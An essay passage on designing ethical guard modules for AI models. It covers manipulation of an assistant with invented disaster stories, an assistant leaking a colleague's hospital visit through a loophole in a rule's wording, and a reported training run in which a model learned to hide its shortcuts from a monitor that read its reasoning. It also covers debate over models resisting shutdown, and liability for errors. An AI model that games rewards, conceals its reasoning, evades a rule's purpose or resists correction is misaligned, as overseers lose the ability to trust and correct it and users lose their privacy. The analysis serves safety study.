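Suppose an assistant is told that a disaster will happen unless it complies with a request, and it chooses whichever option has the lower expected harm. If the disaster would be 99 times as harmful as complying with a false story, the assistant needs only a 1% chance that the story is true. If the disaster would be a million times as harmful, about one chance in a million is enough. Anyone who describes a large enough disaster can therefore get almost anything out of the assistant. The invented alien invasion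 in the AirGapAgent study is an attack of this kind.

A designer can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum probability that the story is true, however terrible it is, and by accepting only evidence that the person asking could not have made up. Neither remedy is perfect, as a frightened colleague on a boat may have no evidence to offer. Petrov's fame is also a poor guide. He made a single decision, and people remember it because it was correct. An assistant with the same disposition, used by millions of people, would face every hoax and misunderstanding they produced.

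### When the assistant keeps the letter and defeats the purpose

Suppose the module forbids any message to the manager that names a clinic, a diagnosis or a treatment. The assistant writes, "I can't tell you where Sam was on Tuesday, but the parking receipt is in the expenses folder." The message breaks no rule, but the manager opens the receipt and learns that Sam was at the hospital.

Lawyers have long argued about such gaps. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover toy cars. Lon Fuller replied by asking about a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, so only the rule's purpose can explain why it might be allowed. The parking receipt raises the reverse problem, since it falls outside the rule's words but within its purpose.

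An assistant can write such a message without anything like malice. If training rewards complete answers and penalises certain words, training will favour complete answers that avoid those words. Google observed something similar when, in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this case to explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

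Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

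If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46. This is only an estimate because the 26% measures signs of cheating, not confirmed cases. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. It was a small run and not part of any model Google released.

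An agent that accepted the reason against cheating would have cheated less, but the penalty instead produced a model that wrote less about cheating. Parents who punish confessions can get the same result from a child. An operator should therefore be careful with a guard that reads the core model's reasoning. If the guard blocks every plan that mentions the clinic, and those blocks later become training data, the model may learn to omit the clinic from its plans while still mentioning it in its emails. Some models may learn this easily. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually able to control what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist.

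### Obedience or judgement

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on 14 September 2026, is the most explicit recent defence of obedience. It is a draft set of rules for the company's own models, released for six weeks of public consultation, and Microsoft plans to use it in development from 2027. Gibson (2026) summarises its main demands in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. Some prohibitions, such as those on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, apply whatever users or operators want. A model must accept correction and shutdown by authorised people. It must not widen the goals it is given, and any agent it delegates work to must observe limits at least as strict. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model should fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

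The case for this approach is that people can check it. A tester can tell whether a model stops when told to, but can hardly tell whether it has good character. Obedience also lets people correct mistakes. *AI는 인간 아냐"...MS AI수장, 앤트로픽 '클로드 헌법' 비판* (정, 2026) reports a related argument against Anthropic by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI. He thinks that a model trained to believe it might have feelings or rights could resist shutdown if it concluded that people were violating those rights. The draft code accordingly rules out legal personhood for AI. Suleyman accepts that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but thinks it has chosen the wrong direction.

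An obedient assistant is only as good as whoever controls its rules, as the robot with the minus sign illustrates. The draft code partly addresses this by preventing users, operators and outside web pages from overriding its prohibitions. But Microsoft still controls those prohibitions, and they don't cover the clinic appointment, so an employer could presumably still instruct an obedient assistant to report the reason for every absence.

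Limits also need interpretation. A ban on helping with cyberattacks covers an attacker who wants a working exploit, but it is less clear what the ban requires when a hospital's engineer asks whether a known flaw could expose patient records. If the model refuses, the flaw may stay open. Applying the ban well requires understanding its purpose, which is already a form of judgement. Requiring models to show their reasoning also carries a risk. A developer who enforced this by penalising reasoning that looks bad could get Google's result and mistake the absence of such reasoning for honesty.

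Supporters of cultivated judgement argue from situations that no rule foresees. OpenAI now wants its models to understand human intentions and values as well as instructions, and *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) describes how Anthropic chose to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" rather than hard-code rules. A model of this kind could help with the coastguard and would probably see the problem with the parking receipt. It might also refuse an employer's instruction to expose its staff, which an obedient assistant would follow.

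But the qualities that make such a model useful also make it hard to verify. Its judgement can be wrong in the same way in every copy, and it may not act the way it says it would. A person of good character usually earns trust through years of decisions that others can observe, but a new model has had only a few months of tests. Its successor may replace it before anyone has learned much about how it behaves.

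The two approaches are less opposed than the argument between the companies suggests. An assistant that wrongly declines a permitted action usually causes delay or annoyance, while one that wrongly takes a forbidden action may cause irreversible harm that nobody agreed to. It therefore seems reasonable to let an assistant use judgement to decline permitted actions or choose among them, but not to go beyond its limits. The assistant on the boat should then say at once that a rule prevents it from answering, and tell the colleague who can authorise disclosure. This will sometimes be too slow, which is a reason to write emergency exceptions broadly, but the risk is worth accepting while nobody can tell a sound exception from a successful deception reliably enough.

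Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents unconvincing and suggest that such machines should not be sold until there are better ones. This advice is hard to apply to language models, which learn moral concepts from human text whether or not their designers want them to. It is still good advice about marketing, because a company that sells a guard module as a "moral" assistant encourages customers to stop checking what the assistant does.

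### Who is responsible when a module errs

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after his trip. When he sued for the difference, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

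The airline's argument is roughly what Johnson feared, that people who treat computer systems as moral agents may lose sight of the designers and companies behind them. Vanderelst and Winfield insist that responsibility for a robot's behaviour always lies with human beings. Even a functionalist can agree, since an employer may be liable for the acts of staff, who are undoubtedly moral agents.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because their makers can no longer predict or control what they do, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee. This argument has some force for a single strange error, but less for a general pattern. A company that releases an assistant knowing that it leaks private details in some share of tasks cannot call the next leak unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which user it would affect.

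The more common difficulty is that many people contributed. Helen Nissenbaum, who later developed contextual integrity, described this "problem of many hands" in the 1990s, along with the habits of treating software bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer. With an ethical reasoning module, it often helps to ask which part failed. If the manager learns about the clinic, any of these explanations might be true:

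| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The policy entitled managers to the reason for every absence | The employer that wrote it |
| The guard checked emails but not shared files | The developer who decided what it would check |
| The model did not recognise "round three" as health information | The developer who relied on it, and the model's provider if it knew of the weakness |
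| Somebody changed the rule without permission | That person, and whoever left the rules unprotected |
| The employee approved a draft that named the clinic | The employee, if the screen made the line easy to notice |

The last row deserves suspicion. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An employee who approves 60 messages a day will eventually approve a bad one. If the company knows this and still relies on the employee's approval, it shifts the blame to the employee without reducing the risk.

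The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage caused by defects, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a breach of privacy alone. An employee in Europe whose diagnosis reached a manager would be more likely to rely on the GDPR, which allows claims for distress against the organisation that controls the data.

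Knowing what the module did helps under either law. An operator should record the version of the rules in force, the facts the module received, its verdict and the message sent. For the draft update, that record would include the oncology appointment, so the operator also has to decide who may read it.
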